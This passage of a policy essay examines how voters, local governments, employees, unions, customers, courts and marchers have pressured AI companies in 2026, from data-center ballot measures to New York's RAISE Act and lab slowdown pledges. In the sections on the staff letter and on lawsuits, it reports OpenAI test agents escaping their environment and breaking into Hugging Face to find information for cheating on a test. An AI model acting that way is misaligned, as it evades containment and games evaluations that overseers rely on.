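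Party explains most of these results, even though they look like a heavy defeat for the AI industry. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Public First supported candidates from both parties, and if its money or message had decided their races, its Republicans should have done about as well as its Democrats. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together succeeded in all eleven of their combined attempts, but both opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so they had only ten targets. Nine were Republicans, in a terrible year for Republicans. Gage herself warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the Democratic wave.

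Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's frontier AI law, in a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Bores lost even though Public First spent nearly twice as much, about $15 million, to support him. Party can't explain the result, since both candidates were Democrats. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's opponent was replaced by another supporter of AI rules.

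Some people saw the midterms as a revolt against AI. The title of Curi (2026), *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake*, quotes Brad Carson, who has an interest in that view because he leads Public First. Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026) reports an analysis by the group Humans First, which found that Republican counties with data center projects moved away from the party. But Republicans lost ground in much of the country, so the finding means little unless those counties moved further than similar ones without projects. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, cites reporting that the effect in rural counties was mixed.

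How much AI appears to matter to voters may depend on how pollsters ask. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Was this the AI election?*, written for the AI policy newsletter Transformer, that fewer than 0.5% of people named AI or data centers as the most important issue in an October *New York Times* and Siena poll that let them name any issue. The figures could both be accurate, because a voter who thinks mainly about prices may still agree that data centers matter when a pollster mentions them, especially if she blames them for her electricity bill. Hashim and colleagues add that a small group can swing a close race if it cares enough, as single-issue voters on guns and abortion have done.

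After the election, Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI hadn't decided people's votes, except on ballot measures and in certain local races. That seems right, because voters turning against technology fortunes in general would probably also have backed California's proposed wealth tax on billionaires, which appeared to be heading for defeat the same night.

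But politicians act on what they believe voters meant. Democrats aired advertisements against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 races, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Many of the winners now think the subject helped them. *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) reports that the new governors of Texas, Georgia and Ohio have all promised to pause data center construction. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less now that it has failed in South Carolina.

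### Towns that voted on data centers

Voters' positions were much clearer when they voted on data centers directly. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) counts direct votes in thirteen states, from Florida to Maine, while other counts give nine or ten. Stan reports that voters voted against data centers in 40 of 41 measures, and the Humans First analysis found that they favored limits in 46 of 47. The one exception in Gage's count was Harwood, North Dakota.

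The totals depend partly on what counts as one measure. In Ohio, all 18 communities that voted chose to restrict data centers, according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*. The headline's total is 21 because Wilmington voted separately on four pieces of land. City leaders there had asked residents to rezone the land for data centers, and about 80% voted no each time.

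In the village of Perry, more than 87% of voters supported a condition on data centers rather than a ban. A data center company that accepts tax incentives must take out a bond, which works somewhat like an insurance policy, to guarantee the tax revenue it has promised. The councillor might want something close to this, since it lets a company build but makes it pay if its promises turn out to be false.

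Piqua's voters went furthest, banning data centers within the city by two to one. They also removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, for having approved a data center for Meta in November 2025.

All ten Ohio communities that voted on banning large data centers passed the bans (The Blade, *Ohio voters reject large data centers in all 10 communities*, 2026). Conserve Ohio, a group of residents from both parties, supported many of these measures. It now wants to amend the state constitution in 2027 to prohibit any data center that draws more than 25 megawatts. Near Upper Sandusky, a city of fewer than 7,000 people, a developer has proposed a gas plant that would supply six times that much power to a single data center. The record turnout in November will make the amendment harder to get on the ballot because the number of signatures Ohio requires depends on how many people voted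 in the last election for governor (Kasler, *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*, 2026).

Most American towns never held a vote, and opponents were most likely to demand one where they expected to win, so these results don't mean that 98% of towns would vote the same way. But the margins were large both in places that usually vote Republican and in places that don't, and Brookings cites a national survey in which only 14% of respondents were willing to live near a data center.

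### How residents block a data center

A developer who wants to build a data center on farmland usually needs the town to rezone the land for industrial use. If the council refuses, the project stops, at least for a while. If the council agrees, residents in many states can collect signatures to put the decision to a vote, or they can replace the council members. In Stokes County, North Carolina, two commissioners lost their primaries days after approving a rezoning for a large project, Heatmap reported.

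Voters can also amend the city's charter, which is in effect its constitution. Edgewater, Florida, has put a data center ban in its charter. A later council can't repeal such a ban in an ordinary vote, so a developer gains nothing by lobbying later councillors. This also makes a mistake hard to correct. If a company later designs a quiet data center that pays for its own power, the town will need another charter vote to allow it. Collingridge would have preferred a rule that expires after a few years unless somebody renews it.

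Many local governments have passed moratoriums on data centers, which give officials time to write rules on noise, water and power. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes several that took effect before any company had applied. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused construction for 18 months, and Harpersville, Alabama, paused it for six. Independence County, Arkansas, is short of water and adopted a pause through 2031 that is hard to distinguish from a ban.

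Governor Kathy Hochul of New York has gone further with the first statewide moratorium, which halts new hyperscale (very large) data centers for a year. Maine had come within one House vote of a statewide ban early in 2026. Even Greg Abbott, then the Republican governor of Texas, ordered a pause in connecting data centers to the state's grid while officials audited them. Abbott lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, who wants a moratorium until the legislature passes new rules.

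People who don't live near a proposed site can still influence who pays for its electricity. In most states, a utility commission decides what power companies may charge and often which plants they may build. Georgia's voters elect its five commissioners. Democrats won two seats in 2025 after campaigning on electricity bills, and in November 2026 they won a third, which gave them control for the first time since 1996. Few people could name their utility commissioner, so a few thousand motivated voters can have more influence in these elections than in a race for governor.

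### Whether blocking buildings slows AI

According to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025. According to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), they blocked or delayed another 45 projects worth $68 billion in the next three months. This was more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking in that period. Data Center Watch is part of 10a Labs, which sells reports on the subject, so it has some interest in the opposition looking important.

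The two quarters add up to $198 billion. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta told investors early in 2026 that they planned to invest about $650 billion that year, mostly in data centers and the equipment inside them. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a project's price covers several years of construction and the four companies also build abroad. Although opponents disrupted a large share of new projects, the four companies still planned to increase their spending by more than half, from about $400 billion in 2025. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, reports that analysts expect spending to stay high in 2027 despite the election.

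One reason is that "blocked or delayed" covers everything from a cancelled project to a four-month wait for a permit, which does a company little harm. The research firm Relae counted only cancellations and found 16 between July and September 2026, worth an estimated $64 billion, compared with seven a year earlier. McLaren reports that local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and stopped another four through zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five.

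A canceled project may also reappear elsewhere, and the number of cancellations doesn't show how often this happens. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarizes journalist Casey Newton's warning that AI companies can move data centers to other states or countries, "or even into space". But moving gets harder as more places refuse. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a moratorium after Google proposed a data center in a neighboring town across the Minnesota border. Data Center Watch has found 843 opposition groups in 49 states, so a developer who leaves one county can expect opposition in the next.

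Some delays would have happened anyway. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* cites a Bloomberg report from spring 2026 that almost half of that year's US data center projects would probably be delayed or canceled, partly because electrical equipment was scarce. If a project can't get electrical transformers until 2028, a town that delays it until 2027 hasn't slowed AI.

Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If capacity doubles every nine months, a real loss of a share *s* of it sets the industry back by 9 × log₂(1 / (1 − *s*)) months. The delay is about six weeks for a 10% loss and nearly eight months for a 45% loss.

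Goldman Sachs has warned investors that moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US data centers. The resulting delay would be far less than eight months, because Goldman expects the moratoria to be short, some projects will move, and the 45% applies only to the United States. Companies that run short of computing power may also protect the training of their next model and raise prices for customers instead. The effect won't come soon, either, because most US data centers due in 2027 are already under construction, according to Curi. But nearly two thirds of the capacity due in 2028 could face delays, largely because Texas accounts for 41% of it.

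Local opposition to data centers probably slows AI development by weeks or perhaps a few months, mainly from 2028. When one town refuses a data center, the company usually builds it somewhere else. Opposition has had a clearer effect on the terms on which companies build. In January 2026, Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity to cover the full cost of supplying its data centers, and to stop asking towns for property tax breaks.

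Such promises could also weaken the opposition. Many residents object to high utility bills, noise and lost farmland rather than to AI itself, and a company can settle those complaints without changing its models. People who fear losing control of AI would then probably lose many allies. Transformer described the same difficulty with a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in spring 2026. It would ban new data centers until Congress passes laws that make AI safe, share its profits and protect electricity customers. Sanders spoke at length about human extinction when he announced the bill, but Ocasio-Cortez did not.

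### New York's frontier AI law

A law can regulate parts of AI development that a zoning board can't. New York's RAISE Act illustrates how far ordinary legislative pressure gets and how long it takes. Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in March 2025. Both chambers passed it by large majorities that June, but Hochul had until the end of the year to decide on it.

Technology companies and investors spent those months lobbying Hochul to reject or weaken the bill. New York governors often agree to sign a bill only if the legislature promises to amend it afterward, so much of the bargaining happens out of public view. By December, Hochul wanted to replace most of the text with language from a milder California law. She and the legislature agreed on a version between the two, and she signed the bill that month.

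| | As the legislature passed it | After the deal with Hochul |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with yearly revenue over $500 million |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |
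| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who oversees it | The attorney general | The attorney general and a new office in the state's financial regulator |

"Critical harm" here means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The change in the second row matters most. The original bill would have made some releases illegal, whereas the final law mainly requires companies to publish a safety plan, follow it and report what goes wrong. The companies reasonably objected to the ban, because nobody knows how to measure whether a model's risk is unreasonable, and a court would have had to decide after the fact. They also benefit from similar rules in New York and California. The public benefit of the smaller fines is harder to see. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to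 Hashim and colleagues, so on average it took in more than the maximum fine for a repeat violation every hour.

Still, the law kept its 72-hour deadline, although California gives companies 15 days. The new office may be the most important part, because the state will have staff whose job is to read the companies' reports. Only the attorney general can sue a company under the law, so a citizen who thinks a company has broken it can complain but can't sue.

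The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, about 22 months after Bores and Gounardes introduced it. AI models went from solving almost none of FrontierMath's hardest problems to almost all of them in less time than that, so a law about specific abilities would have been out of date before anyone could enforce it. The RAISE Act avoids this problem by requiring companies to disclose their own plans and incidents, whatever their models can do. California's version has been in force since January 2026.

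### The federal attempt to override state laws

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, including the one New York was writing. Supporters argued that companies can't follow fifty sets of rules, and that one cautious state could slow the whole country. Opponents replied that Congress had no national rules to replace the state ones.

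Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes how the plan failed in the Senate. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee first accepted a five-year compromise that would have spared laws on child safety and on copying artists' voices and faces. LawAI, a legal research group, then published an analysis showing that the text might not protect those laws. Advocacy groups passed the analysis to Senate leaders, and the conservative activists Steve Bannon and Mike Davis lobbied Blackburn's office. She withdrew her support within about a day, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the plan.

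Groups worried about catastrophic risks from AI helped win that vote, but Transformer doubts they could have won it alone. Blackburn changed her mind out of concern for children and musicians. Transformer thinks the plan would have passed if it had overridden only laws on extreme risks. Culpepper's theory would predict this too, because most voters understand what it means for a chatbot to harm a child, but very few have an opinion on frontier model testing.

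In an executive order in December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from states that kept them. An order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage a small state from passing one. Leading the Future campaigned for a national law in 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from a Republican and a Democrat, would also override some state rules.

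National rules needn't be weaker than state ones. Hashim predicts that early in 2027 the new Congress will pass a stronger bill that requires testing and government approval of the most powerful models and overrides fewer state laws. That would change far more than any town can. But the president can veto the bill, and so far he has preferred voluntary promises such as the White House Accord of September 2026. Hashim's forecast the morning after the election gave Democrats at most 261 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes if every member votes, so Democrats would need at least 29 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

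The details of a national bill therefore matter to voters as much as whether it passes. A bill that sets a minimum standard lets New York demand more, but one that sets a maximum could cancel the 72-hour deadline, even if its title mentions safety.

### A ban and a delay in Europe

The European Union recently brought an AI ban into effect about eleven months after a public outcry, which is fast for a law that covers 27 countries. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexualized pictures of real women and some of children. Governments and members of the public objected loudly. The EU then added a ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, to its AI Act. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's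 *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

The same amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, also delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets welfare payments. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, the rules due to apply from August 2026 will now apply from December 2027, and those due from August 2027 will apply from August 2028. Companies had lobbied for more time, which was reasonable because European bodies hadn't finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow.

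A job applicant rejected by faulty software may never find out, so she is unlikely to protest, whereas victims of a nudification app can see the picture. Public anger therefore led legislators to ban that use of AI while they postponed rules that affect many more people. Citizens who want to influence such a law should read the whole amendment, because the part in the headlines may not be the part that affects them most.

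### Campaigns that only look like grassroots

Because officials pay attention to public anger, companies have a reason to fake public support, a practice called astroturfing. In one of the best-documented cases, people in matching orange shirts filled hearings on a gas plant that the utility Entergy wanted to build in New Orleans, and spoke in favor of it. In 2018 The Lens, a local news site, revealed that many of them were actors paid $60 to attend and $200 to speak. A contractor working for Entergy had hired them through another firm. The city council fined Entergy $5 million but let the plant go ahead.

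Faking written support is even cheaper. The New York attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments in a federal consultation on internet rules were fake. Internet providers had paid for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them, many in the names of real people without their knowledge. The fake comments mostly used stock phrases, which investigators could search for. A language model can now word each comment differently, so checking for identical wording no longer works well.

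AI companies are usually less blatant and fund organizations whose names don't mention them. Transformer reports that some child safety groups left the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition in 2026 after learning that OpenAI was paying for it. Build American AI, which advertised heavily in Ohio before the midterms, is an affiliate of Leading the Future. The other side does this too. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, and a voter who sees an advertisement from one of Public First's super PACs, Jobs and Democracy or Defending Our Values, couldn't tell from the name that an AI company helped pay for it.

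A campaign is deceptive if it hides who pays for it or pretends to have supporters it doesn't have. Taking company money isn't deceptive in itself. Many real groups accept donations, and people who want construction jobs have as much right to speak as people who want quiet. It helps to check whether the group existed before the dispute, has members who can explain its position in their own words, and has ever opposed the company that funds it. Super PACs have to report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but the nonprofits that give to them often don't report theirs, so the filings may name a nonprofit such as Public First Action but not its donors.

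Accusations of astroturfing can also be false. Trump has called opposition to data centers "a China PR thing", which experts told the fact-checking site PolitiFact was an exaggeration. A foreign government would struggle to fake an 80% vote in Wilmington. Online petitions are easier to doubt because anyone in the world can sign them. More than 500,000 people signed one against a project in Tennessee, but that doesn't show what the neighbors think.

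The councillor can deal with most of this by using the sign-up sheet for her hearing to ask speakers where they live and whether anyone is paying them or their organization to be there. People can lie on a form, but a company that gets caught, as Entergy did, will find it much harder to win the council's trust when it next wants a permit.

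## Acting on AI companies as employees, customers and litigants

A town can refuse an AI company a building permit, but it can't decide what the company does inside the building. Employees, customers and courts have more influence over that, because the company needs skilled staff and revenue and has to obey court orders. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible. Less than seven weeks later, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were both calling for a slowdown.

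### From a break-in to a promise

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. OpenAI said the agents were looking for secret information they could use to cheat on the test, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026).

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, names Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. By early August, the letter had 1,324 signers (Willison, 2026). The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet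 or ask anything of their own employers.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, which was easy for them because it was addressed to the government. Meta declined to comment, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter far too mild. If engineers disagreed this badly about whether a bridge was safe, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes him at length but defends the vague wording because it allowed people who disagreed about the size of the danger to sign.

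In August, OpenAI said it would slow work on its next model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). It released Astra on 3 September.

Five days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, summarizes his complaint as that the companies' safety work can't withstand competitive pressure, and that private companies shouldn't make such decisions alone. Coxon didn't call the safety work fake. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic research leader who puts the chance of extinction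 within a decade above 10%, replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

In his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, and that those countries' governments seek a deal with authoritarian governments. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, answered within hours.

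| | Promised that day | Did not promise |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Lasting access for evaluators, like an employee's | To slow down without the others |
| Altman (OpenAI) | The same access | A slower schedule for new models |
| Musk (SpaceX) | Nothing, though he wrote "Dario is right" | Access for evaluators |

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe and let outsiders confirm it. This is less than the headlines suggested, since nobody has to stop training models. So Anthropic didn't break its word when, within a week, it considered releasing a new model to counter Astra's success with business customers. *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company was still evaluating the model's safety and that some investors had begun to doubt its lead.

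Anthropic did slow down somewhat in November. On the 30th, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks, to January. It was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on improving later models.

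### How much the staff caused

Anthropic's leaders wanted a slowdown before their staff publicly asked for anything. In early June the company argued for slowing or suspending AI development, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called for mandatory testing the same month. Altman replied to the September essay that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*), so those talks probably started before Coxon resigned. Amodei attributes his own change of mind to the Hugging Face break-in and AI's growing role in building its successors. He also signed the staff letter himself, which makes it hard to describe the letter as pressure on him.

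The staff may have influenced the timing more. The essay appeared four days after Coxon's posts, in a week of public and congressional anger. A chief executive who already believed most of what Coxon said would have found it awkward to stay silent.

Commercial interest could explain some of it too. The media scholar Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but his *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make rivals adopt testing that Anthropic already does. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in his own company. Musk had a reason to be agreeable, since Anthropic is a major customer for his data centers. O'Callahan (2026), who signed the letter, objects to this sort of suspicion in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* and vouches for the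 signers he knows. He may well be right about them, but a sincere person can also propose something profitable.

Staff pressure works partly through commercial interest. Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to give that reason to the companies they turned down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious reason to tell this story, and in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that candidates may name a practice just to fit in. But the account makes sense, because few people can do this work and every company wants them.

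A promise is better evidence of a change of heart when keeping it requires a sacrifice. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's share price proves little, but investors evidently didn't panic at a short delay, so companies may have more room for caution than they tend to assume. Investors could react differently to longer delays. *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) reports that critics expect shareholders to test the company's commitment to safety.

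The break-in and the speed of progress probably convinced the leaders, and the staff probably got them to say so sooner. There is much less evidence that the staff had made anyone slow down by September. In early November, Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) still reported that Anthropic was speeding up.

### What employees can do that others can't

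Employees know what is happening inside a company, and the company can't easily replace many of them at once. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he was reinstated, and he was back within five days. The same threat could presumably have won a great deal on safety. A much smaller share of employees signed the 2026 letter, and none of them threatened to leave. By a count that Mowshowitz quotes, the signatories were about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

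Google's employees won a narrower dispute in 2018. Thousands signed a letter against helping the Pentagon analyze drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025.

Employees who resign give up high pay. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Resigning can also do harm. Joe Benton, a former member of an Anthropic safety team, wrote three days after Coxon's posts that many safety researchers feel trapped. They fear that less conscientious people will replace them if they leave, and that they may take part in enormous harm if they stay. A worried researcher might therefore do more good by staying and organizing colleagues, as long as she is willing to leave if that fails.

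Most of Coxon's readers were outsiders who couldn't have judged his technical claims, but senators notice when that many people are worried. Bernie Sanders said the next day that he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. But President Trump said "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that wouldn't happen, The Times of Israel reported.

Non-experts can also make it safer for insiders to speak. California's frontier AI law protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, and voters elsewhere can ask for the same protection. Some AI company employees, such as recruiters, lawyers and salespeople, are non-experts themselves, and they can sign a letter too. Lawyers have some leverage when their company is about to sell shares to the public, because it needs them for the sale.

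### What the Hollywood writers won

Workers at companies that buy AI rather than build it can strike over how their employers use it. A strike works by stopping work the employer needs, so it suits workers who are hard to replace and already have a union.

About 11,500 film and television writers went on strike in May 2023 for 148 days. AI was one of several issues, along with pay and the size of writing teams. Under their new contract, a studio can't treat an AI system as a writer or use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay. A studio also can't require writers to use AI, and it must tell them if material it gives them was generated by AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees.

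The writers didn't ban AI. They left open whether studios may train models on their scripts, and the guild reserved the right to argue later that studios may not. The studios had their own reason to accept some of these terms, because American copyright doesn't protect text written entirely by a machine. Still, the writers didn't need to know how a language model works to see that a studio could pay them less for "rewriting" a machine's draft.

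Later contracts extended the idea from scripts to performers' bodies and voices. Film and television actors struck the same year and won rules on consent and payment for digital replicas. Video game performers struck for almost eleven months from July 2024. They won similar rules and the right to withdraw consent during a strike, so that a company can't use their replicas to break it.

During their strike, the writers went nearly five months without pay for writing, and camera crews and caterers, who had no vote on it, lost work too. Union contracts also expire after a few years, so members have to defend the AI terms each time they bargain, by which time AI may be much better at their jobs. Workers whom AI can already replace can't win much by stopping work. Translators who work alone had little chance of copying the writers' strike.

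Nurses are in a better position because a hospital can't run a night shift without them. Nearly 15,000 New York nurses went on strike in January 2026, and their union won raises and contract language on AI. A nurse who wants the right to overrule scheduling software has a better chance if she asks before the hospital buys it, because her employer will resist more after paying for it. None of this affects how fast companies train frontier models, but strikes over AI have changed how employers use it and occasionally what material they can use.

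### When customers leave

Anyone who subscribes to a chatbot can cancel in a few minutes and use another. Monash Lens' *How consumers can influence who controls AI* argues that the public can put pressure on AI companies by choosing products from ethical ones, but gives no example of this working. A campaign in early 2026 provides some evidence.

On 27 February, OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified work. Hours earlier, the government had moved against Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Angry customers urged one another to quit ChatGPT. The next day, Americans uninstalled the app almost four times as often as the day before, according to the research firm Sensor Tower. Downloads of Claude rose by about half, and it became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

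Within days, Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance but kept the contract. Customers deserve some of the credit for the change, but hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had also publicly backed Anthropic's limits, and lawyers had criticized the first version.

The boycott's effect on revenue is harder to find. Uninstall figures are hard to interpret without the normal daily number for comparison, and a user can delete an app and keep paying. OpenAI's annualized revenue was at most about $21 billion at the end of 2025, based on the combined figure for the three companies and Anthropic's share of it. It passed $40 billion in July 2026. If the boycott slowed that growth, the effect was too small to see.

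A $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year, so roughly 1.7 million subscribers would have to cancel for a year to cost OpenAI 1% of its revenue. But a hospital group with 5,000 such subscriptions can cancel them all in one meeting, and a nurse on its purchasing committee has far more influence there than she does as an individual customer.

Boycotts can succeed without doing much damage to sales. Brayden King, who studied boycotts of American companies from 1990 to 2005, found that roughly a quarter of those covered by the national press won some concession. Press coverage mattered more than the number of people who stopped buying, and companies whose reputations were already slipping gave in more readily. This fits the ChatGPT campaign, in which OpenAI changed its wording long before it could have known how much business it had lost.

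Most boycotts fade quickly, and some provoke the other side. When people boycotted the food company Goya in 2020 because its chief executive had praised Trump, his supporters bought more of its products. Sales rose by 22% for two weeks and were back to normal within a month. Cancelling an AI subscription also does little to slow AI development, because someone who moves from ChatGPT to Claude is still paying a frontier developer. But switching can reward one company for a particular refusal, especially if customers tell both companies why they did it.

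### Going to court

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, pay for harm and sometimes change a product, even if the company doesn't care about its reputation. The plaintiff usually needs an injury that a court recognizes. Injured families can often find a lawyer who will work for a share of the winnings, but they need to be able to endure years of argument about a traumatic event.

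In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play fictional characters. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of intimate conversations with one of them. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case continue, and declined for the time being to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The company announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

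That is one of the clearest cases of a non-expert helping to change an AI product. She had help from other parents' lawsuits and an inquiry by federal regulators. The change took about a year, which is quick for a lawsuit. But a settlement leaves the legal question open, so the next family has to argue it again.

A lawsuit can win a large settlement without giving AI companies a reason to train fewer models. Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying pirated books to train its models, and in 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Anthropic takes in that much in about seventeen days at its average rate for the first half of 2026. The judge had also ruled that training on lawfully purchased books was legal, so the case gave companies a strong reason to pay for the books they use.

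California's suit against OpenAI may matter more for frontier AI. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state sued on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Companies often escape liability for harm that no reasonable company would have foreseen. OpenAI has called the break-in "unprecedented", which could help it argue that nobody expected agents to behave this way. That defense will be weaker if something similar happens again. Amodei wrote in September that every frontier company should act as if the break-in had happened to it, and a lawyer could quote this against any company that didn't.

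An ordinary Californian couldn't easily have brought this case, because the break-in didn't injure her. The state's attorney general, whom Californians elect, can act for the public. A resident of another state can ask candidates for attorney general whether they would bring a similar case.

Courts mostly deal with harm after it happens. That works tolerably when a dangerous product injures people one at a time, because each payment gives the company a reason to fix the product, but it works badly for a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth, since a bankrupt company can't pay the rest. Amodei and Mowshowitz don't want AI laws to weaken companies' existing liability, but they also don't think liability is enough to ensure safety.

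### What marches change

Almost anyone can join a march, because it takes an afternoon and doesn't require them to work for an AI company, subscribe to its products or have been harmed by them. Marchers show politicians that some people care enough to turn up, and they meet others who may later vote, donate or organize together.

The best evidence that attending protests matters comes from a study of the Tea Party, a conservative American movement whose supporters held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009. Rain reduced attendance at some of them. Because rain doesn't depend on an area's politics, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues could estimate the effect of attendance by comparing rainy places with similar dry ones in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013). Dry places had larger rallies, and Republicans did better there in the next year's congressional elections. Each extra protester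 brought Republicans more than one extra vote, apparently because people who attended went on to persuade others.

Protests can also affect companies directly. Brayden King and Sarah Soule found in 2007 that protests against American companies between 1962 and 1990 tended to lower their share prices slightly, mostly when newspapers covered them and when they concerned workers or customers. Violence tends to make protests less effective. Omar Wasow's 2020 study of the civil rights era found that peaceful protests won voters' sympathy, while violent ones pushed white voters toward candidates who promised order.

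These findings suggest different uses for the two protests of November 2026. On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. Coxon spoke there. Eleven days later, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more powerful model to build more powerful AI. Nolan describes this as a response to the critics' concerns. But some of those critics were safety researchers who had broken with Anthropic, and it would be hard to plan the transfer of more than 100 employees in eleven days. The protesters drew attention to an argument that insiders were already making.

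The marchers in London on 21 November were better placed to influence Parliament than to influence Anthropic. Members of Parliament depend on British voters, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but British law has limited power over how an American company trains a model in the United States. If the Tea Party rallies are a guide, the march will matter most if those who attended keep meeting in their own constituencies. Marches more often fail because everyone goes home without having asked a particular official for anything specific.

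### Whether pressure hands the lead to careless companies

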